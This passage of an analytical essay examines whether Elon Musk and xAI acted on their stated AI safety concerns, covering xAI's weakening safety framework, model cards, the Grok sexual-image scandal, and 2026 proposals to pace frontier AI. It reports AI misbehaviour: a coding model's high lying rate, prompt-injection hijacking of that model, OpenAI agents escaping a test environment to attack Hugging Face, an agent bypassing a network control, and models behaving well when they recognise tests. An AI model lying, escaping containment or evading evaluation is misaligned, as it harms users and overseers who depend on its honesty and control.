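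They are also hard to reconcile with his claim that AI would be safer if he built it. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's AI hated several groups of people, and called this "misanthropic and evil". Three months later he was renting Anthropic an entire data centre. He may have changed his mind, and around the time he attacked the company he had also praised its work on tracing deception inside models. But if he still believed what he wrote in February, he was making it more likely that an AI with bad values would arrive first.

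The leases gave Musk a practical means of slowing a leading laboratory, which he lacked in 2023. After the fixed periods end, he can withdraw a large amount of computing power from Anthropic at three months' notice. Someone concerned mainly about the danger of AI might have made that option part of a bargain over safety. The only reason Musk gave for wanting a short term was that his own company might need the chips.

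### "Sell compute because we can't compete"

On 23 November 2026, The New York Times published an account of how Musk had been running the AI division. In August, he had temporarily replaced the name of the engineers' group chat with a message. IBTimes UK relayed that the chat had hundreds of members and that Musk also showed them data on how far they trailed their competitors.

Musk reportedly told the engineers to justify the chips they used, and warned that he might fire anyone who wasted them while the company was struggling to compete. He wrote that such waste betrayed their team. He also told them that revenue per chip mattered more than test scores. Anthropic and Google were paying for capacity, so chips used for Grok could otherwise have been rented out. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Times that renting out computing power was earning SpaceX much more than Grok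 was.

Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, put the rent from the two companies at more than half of SpaceX's income. That seems to be a mistake, because the whole AI division, including Grok and Cursor, brought in just over half of revenue in the third quarter, and Google's payments were not due to begin until October.

SpaceX reorganised the division in stages. In September it dropped its AI companions, which were animated characters that chatted with users, and moved Tesla engineers from a project called Digital Optimus to work on Grok's core abilities. In November Michael Nicolls, the former Starlink executive who had run the division since April, told staff they were falling behind Anthropic. He also broke up the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video, and some of its members lost their jobs.

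The Times' account rests on private messages and meetings, and most readers got it second-hand, so the tone is hard to judge. The chat name could have been an admission of defeat or a taunt meant to make engineers work harder. A taunt fits better with the rest of what Musk did that autumn, when he cut side projects and assigned staff to Grok's main abilities, as a company does when it still wants to catch up.

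Musk was also preparing to rent out more capacity. At the Times' DealBook conference on 18 November, he said Anthropic was very likely to stay and wanted far more, perhaps another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic had not confirmed such a contract. If it signed one, SpaceX would supply a rival with more than ten times the power that Colossus 2 had in September, while continuing to train Grok 5.

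## Safety rules, testing and releases at xAI

Musk controlled xAI and was free to set its rules, though he could not make other laboratories pause. Those rules are in xAI's safety framework, a document in which a developer publishes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a limit. xAI published its first draft in February 2025, and the version in force since June 2026 has no numerical limits.

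### The Seoul promise

xAI did not start writing the framework entirely on its own initiative. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and fifteen other AI companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They were to do so by the next summit, in Paris the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. This was a conditional commitment to stop, and the condition was danger, whatever rivals did.

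xAI dated its draft 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. It met the deadline, but the draft covered only "future models not currently in development". That excluded Grok 3, which came out a week later. It probably excluded Grok 4 as well, because xAI later disclosed that it had begun training that model in about September 2024. The company's two biggest releases of 2025 therefore fell outside the rules it had promised.

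Most of the limits in the draft were also blank. xAI wrote "X%" in their place, with an example in brackets, and left the blanks in when it reissued the draft ten days later. It had promised an updated version within three months, by 10 May. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported in mid-May that nothing had appeared. The finished framework is dated 20 August, 102 days late. Some companies had still published no policy by December 2025, when METR counted only twelve that had, including xAI.

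### What xAI changed after the draft

The draft covered malicious use, such as a terrorist asking for help with a biological weapon, and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop the AI. For malicious use, xAI proposed score limits on several published tests of dangerous knowledge and skill. The last column below gives the scores that xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) later reported for Grok 4 with its safeguards removed.

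| Test | Example limit in the draft | Human experts | Grok 4 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (practical laboratory problems) | 15% | 22.1% | 60–71% |
| BioLP-bench (finding the error in a biology protocol) | 20% | 38.4% | 44–47% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology, multiple choice) | 65% | not given | 87–88% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | not given | 43% |
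| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous computer security, multiple choice) | 50% | not given | 79% |

Grok 4 scored far above every example limit in the draft, but this was not necessarily a breach. The limits seem to apply to scores with the safeguards on, and Grok 4 was given only the text questions in the virology test. Still, to meet the limits, the safeguards would have had to suppress most of the model's knowledge.

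In August xAI kept most of these tests but dropped the limits on them. Instead, it required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set written with the biosecurity group SecureBio. There is a good argument for this change, because extensive knowledge of biology makes a model useful to honest researchers, and the danger lies in the answers it gives to dishonest ones. But the question set is internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

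The changes on loss of control are harder to defend. xAI had proposed measuring a model's preference for power and its resistance to having its values changed, with example limits for both. These tests were experimental, and the company may have decided they didn't work. But they addressed the danger Musk had been describing since 2014 more directly than anything else in the draft. In August xAI removed them, leaving a limit on dishonesty and a test of sycophancy with no limit.

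The August version also weakened the language about emergencies. In the draft, xAI "would" shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely, and "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent threat. In the August version, xAI "may" do either. The draft treated safeguards as adequate only if a model's results were within the limits, but the August version replaced this with a promise to "balance various factors". Both versions allowed xAI to release a model that failed a test if the expected benefits outweighed the risks.

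| Version | Numerical limits | If a running system becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Examples only | xAI "would" shut it down |
| August 2025 | Under 1 in 2 dishonest answers; under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | xAI "may" shut it down |
| December 2025 | The same two | xAI "may" shut it down |
| June 2026 | None | xAI "may" shut it down |

xAI wrote the December version to comply with a new Californian law on frontier AI, and the June version follows the safety chapter of a European Union code of practice. xAI did improve some things in June. It added large-scale manipulation to its list of risks, promised a full risk assessment at least once a year, and aimed to protect its models from state-sponsored thieves as well as private ones. However, it removed the two remaining limits and the section on public transparency and outside review. It now refers to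 "risk tiers" without publishing where one ends and the next begins.

### Does any clause require a pause?

The first three versions have no clause that would stop xAI from training a model. Their limits apply to deployment, and their emergency measures apply to systems already running.

The June 2026 framework comes closer. Under it, xAI will "only proceed with the development," release or use of a model if it judges the risks acceptable. Read literally, this obliges the company to stop training a model it considers too dangerous, which is roughly what it promised in Seoul two years earlier. This is a real commitment, but xAI decides which risks are acceptable, and because it has published no limits, an outsider could hardly show that it had decided wrongly. The framework also doesn't mention stopping if rivals stop, and a promise of that kind would have been the best test of Musk's sincerity.

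### One limit worked through

xAI published a numerical limit for the MASK honesty test, requiring a dishonesty rate below 50%. The test has 1,000 questions, so a model could lie on 499 of them and pass.

Grok 4's rate of 43 per cent is about 430 lies, comfortably inside the limit. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 lied on about 490. On a new set of 1,000 similar questions, chance alone would move that result by about three percentage points either way:

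1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031

Its underlying rate could therefore have been between about 46 and 52 per cent, and xAI could not be confident that the model met the limit.

The scoring method also makes a model with inconsistent beliefs look more honest, because an answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief, while the rate is calculated over all questions. If a model has consistent beliefs on only 800 of 1,000 questions and lies on 430 of those, its official rate is 43 per cent, but it lied on 54 per cent of the questions where it had a consistent belief.

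The first clear failure came six days after xAI set its limit of 50 per cent. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a lying rate of 71.9 per cent for a new programming model. xAI released the model anyway. Without mentioning the limit, it explained that people would use the model for writing code and were unlikely to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns".

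*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the limit had no exception for coding models. xAI could have invoked the clause about benefits outweighing risks, but only after admitting the breach. xAI's excuse is also weaker than it looks, because it acknowledged in the same card that customers could use the model for general chat.

AI Lab Watch, the newsletter that republished the post, made the more basic objection that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing goals that people would hate). This seems mostly right. A chatbot that follows an instruction to act as a dishonest press officer may still be controllable, and one that passes the test could still be dangerous in other ways. Another result in the card deserved more attention. Attackers in one test managed to hijack the model and give it a new task, such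 as sending out private data, 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Grok 4. Programmers give a coding model access to their files, so hijacking was probably the more immediate danger for this product.

### Grok 4 without a safety report

xAI's framework was still overdue when the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no model card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that leading developers normally issue with a new model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had never joined the White House agreement of July 2023 under which other companies promised such reports. But at Seoul it had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risks.

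Researchers at two rival laboratories publicly criticized the release. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", while acknowledging that he worked for a competitor. Google and OpenAI had both released models before the reports on them were ready, but xAI published no report at all and did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed.

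Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The card appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the release. It showed that Grok 4 scored about three times as high as human experts on troubleshooting virology experiments. xAI said it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in an internal test with its safeguards on.

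Those figures describe the product in August. According to the LessWrong post, xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to Grok's system prompt only late that month, and the company credited such instructions with greatly reducing harmful answers. If the post is right, the public used a model with expert-level virology skills for about six weeks without one of its main safeguards.

Competition might explain why xAI hurried the release, but it doesn't explain well why the company stayed silent afterwards. If Hendrycks was right that the tests existed, publishing a summary would have taken a few days and revealed very little to rivals. A founder who feared AI and felt forced to race should have been willing to publish at least that.

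### The later model cards

xAI got better at publishing cards, and by 2026 they were much longer. The results in them were mixed. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model answered 5 to 7 per cent of harmful requests on the internal test where Grok 4 had answered practically none.

By April 2026 xAI was also training directly against bad behaviour. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes using a language model to judge how undesirable an answer was and lowering the reward accordingly. This is a sensible method, with the known weakness that a model may learn to deceive in ways the judge doesn't detect. xAI also switched to a modified version of MASK, which makes it harder to judge compliance with the framework then in force, because that framework still had a limit based on MASK.

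Grok 4.5 followed in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk again called his model "maximally truth-seeking". The company, now called SpaceXAI, divided the safety part of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* into sections on general refusals, child safety, weapons, self-harm, bias, dishonesty and sycophancy.

The model card for Grok 4.6 is dated 12 August 2026, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) confirms was the model's release date. This was real progress after the six-week wait for Grok 4's card. However, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that its main purpose is to describe what the model can do. About 21 pages cover coding, office work, engineering and search, and about 12 cover cyberattacks, biology, jailbreaks and behaviour. The card no longer has a section on bias, a subject Musk had complained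 about since TruthGPT. Five days after the release, the company issued a revision correcting several results, including those on self-harm and dishonesty.

SpaceX claimed that Grok 4.7, released in September, set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests, one in biology and one in computer security (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). If independent testers confirm the scores, this would be the first time Grok led the industry in safety results at launch.

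### The sexual-image scandal

xAI's most damaging failure came from a feature that the cards for its language models did not test. In late December 2025, users of X began replying to photographs of women with requests for Grok to put them in a bikini or something more revealing, and Grok posted the altered pictures in public. Some of the people in the photographs were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

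On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, which did little to protect the people in the pictures. About five days later it said it had blocked all users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British and Californian authorities had opened investigations. Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, but this did not address the many complaints about images of children in bikinis or transparent clothes.

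xAI had plenty of warning. In May 2025, in its report on the missed deadline, Dataconomy mentioned that Grok would undress photographs of women when asked. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late January by a group that reviews technology for families, traced the spread of these images back to the summer of 2025. It also found that teenagers could easily reach Grok's adult features, and that the chatbot gave detailed explanations of dangerous ideas even in its Kids Mode.

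The image-editing scandal tested whether xAI acts on a known problem before the public forces it to, which matters for catastrophes too. Blocking the edits took about two weeks once governments were threatening bans, and doing it in the summer would hardly have slowed Grok's development. Musk's defenders could fairly say that a man can fear superintelligence and still be relaxed about what people do with an image editor. xAI's framework concerned catastrophes, which it defined in December as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage.

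In its framework, xAI from August 2025 presented Grok's presence on X as a safety measure, because the public could watch the chatbot and the company could respond quickly to what it saw. In July, xAI had discovered a fault only after Grok made antisemitic posts, and in December it discovered another only after Grok produced sexual images of children. Waiting for problems to happen in public is tolerable for rude jokes, but it is unusable for risks such as biological weapons.

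On 1 December 2026 New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the state's 83-page complaint, which alleges that Grok "has created and provided" child sexual abuse material to users in New Mexico, including material showing real children who live there. The attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says the companies ignored years of warnings. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If the state proves that Musk knew and did nothing, the case will be better evidence about him than anything in xAI's published documents.

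### How outsiders rated xAI

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also grades AI developers on safety. Its December 2025 index used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A panel of outside experts gave the grades, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

| Developer | Grade | Score |
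|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.98 |

xAI came fourth of eight, but it was much closer to the bottom than to third place. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people, so the leaders' grades are hardly reassuring either. The panel graded before the image scandal and before the longer cards of 2026.

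Other raters were harsher. Dataconomy reported that SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, had called xAI's practices "very weak" before xAI finished its framework. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on Stanford's December 2025 transparency index, tied for last with the image company Midjourney, while IBM scored 95. The index measures openness about data, computing and use more than it measures safety. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, for instance, found that xAI had not directly answered a question about how it uses customers' data in training.

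### Musk and xAI on regulation

Musk's support for a California bill, SB 1047, in August 2024 is the best evidence that he would accept limits on his own company. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk wrote that backing it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it.

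This support could have hurt Musk, because the bill would soon have covered his own company. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. By xAI's dates, the company began training Grok 3 about a month after he endorsed the bill, and Epoch estimates that the model used more than four times the threshold amount of compute. xAI could not expect a lighter burden than its rivals, since it was about to train a model as large as theirs. This weakens the cynical reading that Musk backed the bill because a new laboratory gains when the leaders slow down. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

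In July 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright as harmful to innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta signed none of it. Signing required little extra of xAI, because the code is a way to show compliance with a law that applies to large developers whether or not they sign. It did have some effect, since the June 2026 framework uses the safety chapter's categories and procedure.

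At the end of December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that it forced the company to give away trade secrets. At about the same time, xAI added a disclosure under that law to its framework, but the disclosure revealed very little. It described the data as a mixture of public web pages, purchased and internal material, and user data, amounting to "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens". In April 2026, xAI also sued Colorado on free-speech grounds over a law against discrimination by AI systems.

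Musk and xAI have supported or accepted rules about catastrophic danger, and resisted rules about data, copyright and bias. This fits Musk's stated beliefs, since he fears superintelligence and regards much other regulation as censorship. It also fits xAI's commercial interests, because the rules it fought would have affected its business immediately, while those it accepted mostly required documents. SB 1047 is the exception, since it included outside audits and penalties. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) reported that by the time SpaceX sold shares to the public, the company was warning investors about a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok.

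### Dan Hendrycks and the second call for a pause

Hendrycks had advised xAI since its launch in 2023, for a symbolic salary of one dollar and no shares. He had some influence, since xAI built much of its first framework around MASK and the virology test, both of which he co-authored. But as an adviser he could not delay a release, and in July 2025 he assured the public that tests existed while the company withheld the results.

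On 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at The New York Times' DealBook conference. According to *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the moderator introduced him as someone who had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until a few hours earlier. The moderator did not name the companies, but xAI was the best known of those Hendrycks had advised, so he had probably left it that day.

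Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that AI companies had blocked them for years, which left "a more blunt intervention". His proposed pause would exempt specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes. Laboratories could keep selling access to existing models while making them more reliable and secure. On the same panel, Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink with Musk, objected that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

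Musk would lose much more from this proposal than he did from the 2023 letter, because the proposal would presumably stop Grok 5. He would keep much of his rental business, though, since Anthropic could still use the Colossus chips to serve customers.

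## The 2026 endorsement of a slowdown and what followed

Unlike in 2023, Musk had a working laboratory by the summer of 2026, and it would lose something in a slowdown. In a July interview with The Economist, he expressed doubt that anyone should press a stop button and proposed that the leading laboratories inspect each other's models.

### Rivals as inspectors

Musk wanted the leading companies to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company would let its rivals test a new model for a week or two before release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would act only if someone had flagged a security problem that the company was not working to fix. Musk doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model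 was fit for release.

Asked when this should start, Musk said "immediately". He now thought six months, the length of the pause he had called for in 2023, was a long time to wait.

He added some detail on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reported that he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies to take part. Each would run its own tests on the others' models, which he said would be better than "grading your own homework". The tests would check for such things as help with biological or nuclear weapons, or deliberate deception.

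The idea has real merits. Rival laboratories have the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them, and they could begin without waiting for a law. Several examiners should also catch more than one. If each of four rivals had a 30 per cent chance of spotting a particular fault, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would find it is:

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 per cent

In practice the gain would be smaller, because laboratories that use similar tests will miss similar faults.

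Musk did not specify which models would qualify, or whether rivals would see them with the safeguards removed. Testers remove safeguards to learn what a model could do if someone broke them. He also gave nobody the power to delay a release, so a developer could hear an objection and go ahead. A rival might raise a false alarm to hold up a competitor, or go easy on one in the hope of similar treatment. Early access would also help anyone who wanted to copy the model. OpenAI, whose models xAI had already used for distillation, might want assurances before handing over an unreleased one.

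A more basic problem is that a test just before release comes late. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo evaluates AI models and was preparing to place staff inside laboratories, so it had an interest in the argument, but its point about timing is valid anyway. Musk recorded the July interview before OpenAI disclosed the attack, but he knew about it by the summit, where he still described a review that would take place before release.

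When Musk made his proposal, xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities and threats. His plan went further than the forum, whose members did not show each other unreleased models. But joining would have been an easy way to get the regular calls he wanted. Musk accepted that he would have to put aside his feud with Altman, and told The Economist, "if we have to talk, we'll talk".

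Musk also didn't need anyone's agreement to go first. xAI released Grok 4.6 three weeks after the interview appeared and Grok 4.7 a week after the summit. It could have offered either model to a rival for two weeks, but there is no public sign that it did.

Rival review would have suited xAI in one respect, because a company that is behind can learn more from inspecting the leaders' models than the leaders can learn from its models. On the day Grok 4.5 came out, two weeks before the interview, Musk conceded that Anthropic's Fable was "definitely better", according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*. The advantage to xAI would probably have been small, since a week or two with a model reveals little about how to build it, and the plan would have exposed Grok to the same scrutiny.

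### "Dario is right"

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He also took the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

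He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to an employee's. They check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
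3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

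Musk replied on X the same day, "Dario is right." Amodei had rejected the letter Musk signed, though someone who wanted a pause in 2023 could easily settle for pacing in 2026. As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed, Musk's reply supported the argument without naming any policy. Altman was more specific, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

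On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that listed a post by Musk among the companies' calls for outside evaluators. If this was the three-word reply, as seems likely, the signatories read it generously. They wanted evaluators that were not owned or governed by any frontier company and had no other significant business with one. Those conditions would rule out the rival laboratories that Musk had proposed as inspectors two days after his reply.

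Musk soon qualified his agreement. He seems to have agreed with Amodei about the danger but only partly about the remedy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public. Amodei had asked for the capabilities themselves to improve more slowly. Musk's version would let a laboratory keep building stronger models and using them internally, which is where the trouble at OpenAI began.

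Critics were suspicious of Amodei's motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic's lead slightly weakens the case that Musk was acting out of self-interest. The 2023 pause would have let him catch up, whereas a slowdown for everyone would help keep Anthropic ahead of him and might reduce its need for the chips he was renting to it. Backing the essay was therefore not obviously in his interest, if he expected it to have any effect.

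### "Keep accelerating"

In the week after his reply, Musk described xAI's planned models. According to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*, he expected Grok 4.7 to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0. He said Grok 4.9 would probably be in the class of OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable, and Grok 5 might be "better than anything". Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, was about to finish its initial training and begin reinforcement learning. xAI therefore very probably had a large training run in progress when Musk endorsed the slowdown, and he gave no sign of reconsidering the run.

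xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, nine days after "Dario is right". Three days later, Musk wrote that he was "cautiously optimistic" that SpaceX would have a model at the level of Fable or GPT-6 in two to three months. A user replied that Anthropic and OpenAI could have better models by then. Musk answered that SpaceX would "keep accelerating" and could reach "pole position" in about six months if its rate of improvement held. He based this on how quickly SpaceX could bring computing power online.

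Musk was defending his company's prospects to a doubter, and he didn't mention Amodei or withdraw his support. The posts don't conflict with the first of Amodei's steps, because a company can improve its models quickly and still let evaluators in. They are much harder to reconcile with the essay's main demand. When the user suggested that the leaders would keep advancing, Musk promised to move faster, and he attached no condition about safety or about what the others might agree to.

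His forecasts deserve some doubt. In June, he promised a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. xAI had released three new versions of Grok by late September, but Asianet Newsable judged that it had not kept to that schedule.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* described a one-page agreement with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for the whole arrangement.

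Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord was voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it also has no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026) summed up the day's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

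The accord does not limit the pace of development, but it contains two things Musk had backed. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which resembles his calls between laboratories, and the external auditor is a weaker form of Amodei's embedded evaluator. By signing, Musk also made a promise about his own company, which he had not done in the 2023 letter or the three-word reply.

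By then, the second of Amodei's steps was unlikely to succeed, whatever Musk did. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump had rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China had dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". But Musk could take the first step without either government.

### What xAI has done since

xAI appears to have done very little about pacing between September and early December 2026. It had not publicly named an outside evaluator with staff-like access, and no rival had reported testing a Grok model before release. There was no public record of xAI pausing or delaying a training run for safety reasons, or of any joint agreement on safety beyond the accord. Grok 5 was late, but nothing connects the delay to caution.

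Some of this could have happened in private. The accord commits xAI to finding an auditor, and xAI may have been negotiating with one. But Musk had urged rivals to open their models to each other "immediately", and a company doing so would have had good reason to announce it.

The only cutback that became public was made for commercial reasons. It affected Grok Bot, xAI's most autonomous product, an agent with its own computer in the cloud that keeps working after the user has left. Musk had suggested in September that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, but xAI expanded the use of Grok Bot over the next six weeks. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early, Elon Musk explains what* (2026) reported company figures showing that Grok Bot's daily users rose from under 100,000 in early September to over 600,000 by late October. When subscribers complained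 about tighter limits, Musk explained on 1 November that "the cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue".

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI paused its work several times. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) added that the company had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training bypassed a network control, OpenAI stopped that agent's training run and announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the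 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's pauses were smaller. The company disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Earlier that year, it had at first refused to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was so good at finding security holes.

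Both companies kept competing, and customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI added two GPT-6 models in the same week.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had started working with evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research and METR, and presented them as fulfilling the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but found that they fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's later essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded that the laboratories in general were holding back from full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. xAI would presumably have the same worry, so the first step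 of admitting evaluators is a little harder than it looks.

The best excuse for xAI is that OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to their own accidents. xAI had disclosed no comparable accident, and weaker models may be less able to cause one. But Amodei had already written, in the essay Musk endorsed, that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If he was right about that too, xAI should at least have reviewed its own training for similar behaviour and told the public what it found.

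### Can a follower race without moving the frontier?

Musk's defenders can argue that a slowdown mainly concerns the leading companies, because the most dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest models. If xAI builds something that Anthropic and OpenAI already have, the world's most capable AI is no more capable than before. On this view, "Dario is right" is compatible with "keep accelerating" as long as xAI is still catching up.

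This works only until xAI catches up, and Musk was aiming for first place. His two forecasts of 24 September even imply how fast he thought xAI was going. Take as the unit the progress that the leaders make in a month. Let xAI start *g* units behind them and advance *v* units a month. If it reaches the leaders' September level after 2.5 months, the middle of his range, and draws level with them after six, then:

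2.5*v* = *g*

6*v* = *g* + 6

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3.5*v* = 6, so *v* is about 1.7 and *g* about 4.3. This means xAI was roughly four months behind and improving 1.7 times as fast as the leaders.

Now suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI halve their pace and xAI doesn't change its own. It would draw level when:

1.7*t* = 4.3 + 0.5*t*

xAI would then catch up with the slowed leaders after about three and a half months instead of six, and would lead from then on. By the sixth month it would have taken AI as far as the leaders would have without slowing down, so their restraint would have gained nothing by that date. A follower as fast as Musk claimed xAI was could therefore undo a slowdown by ignoring it.

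Catching up is easier than leading, since a follower can copy methods and learn from its rivals' models, so xAI's speed would probably fall as it got closer to them. Alberto expected other companies to find it hard to catch Anthropic and OpenAI at all. In November, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relayed a report that Musk had admitted as much to his employees. The defence may well succeed, but mostly because xAI was failing to do what Musk had said it would.

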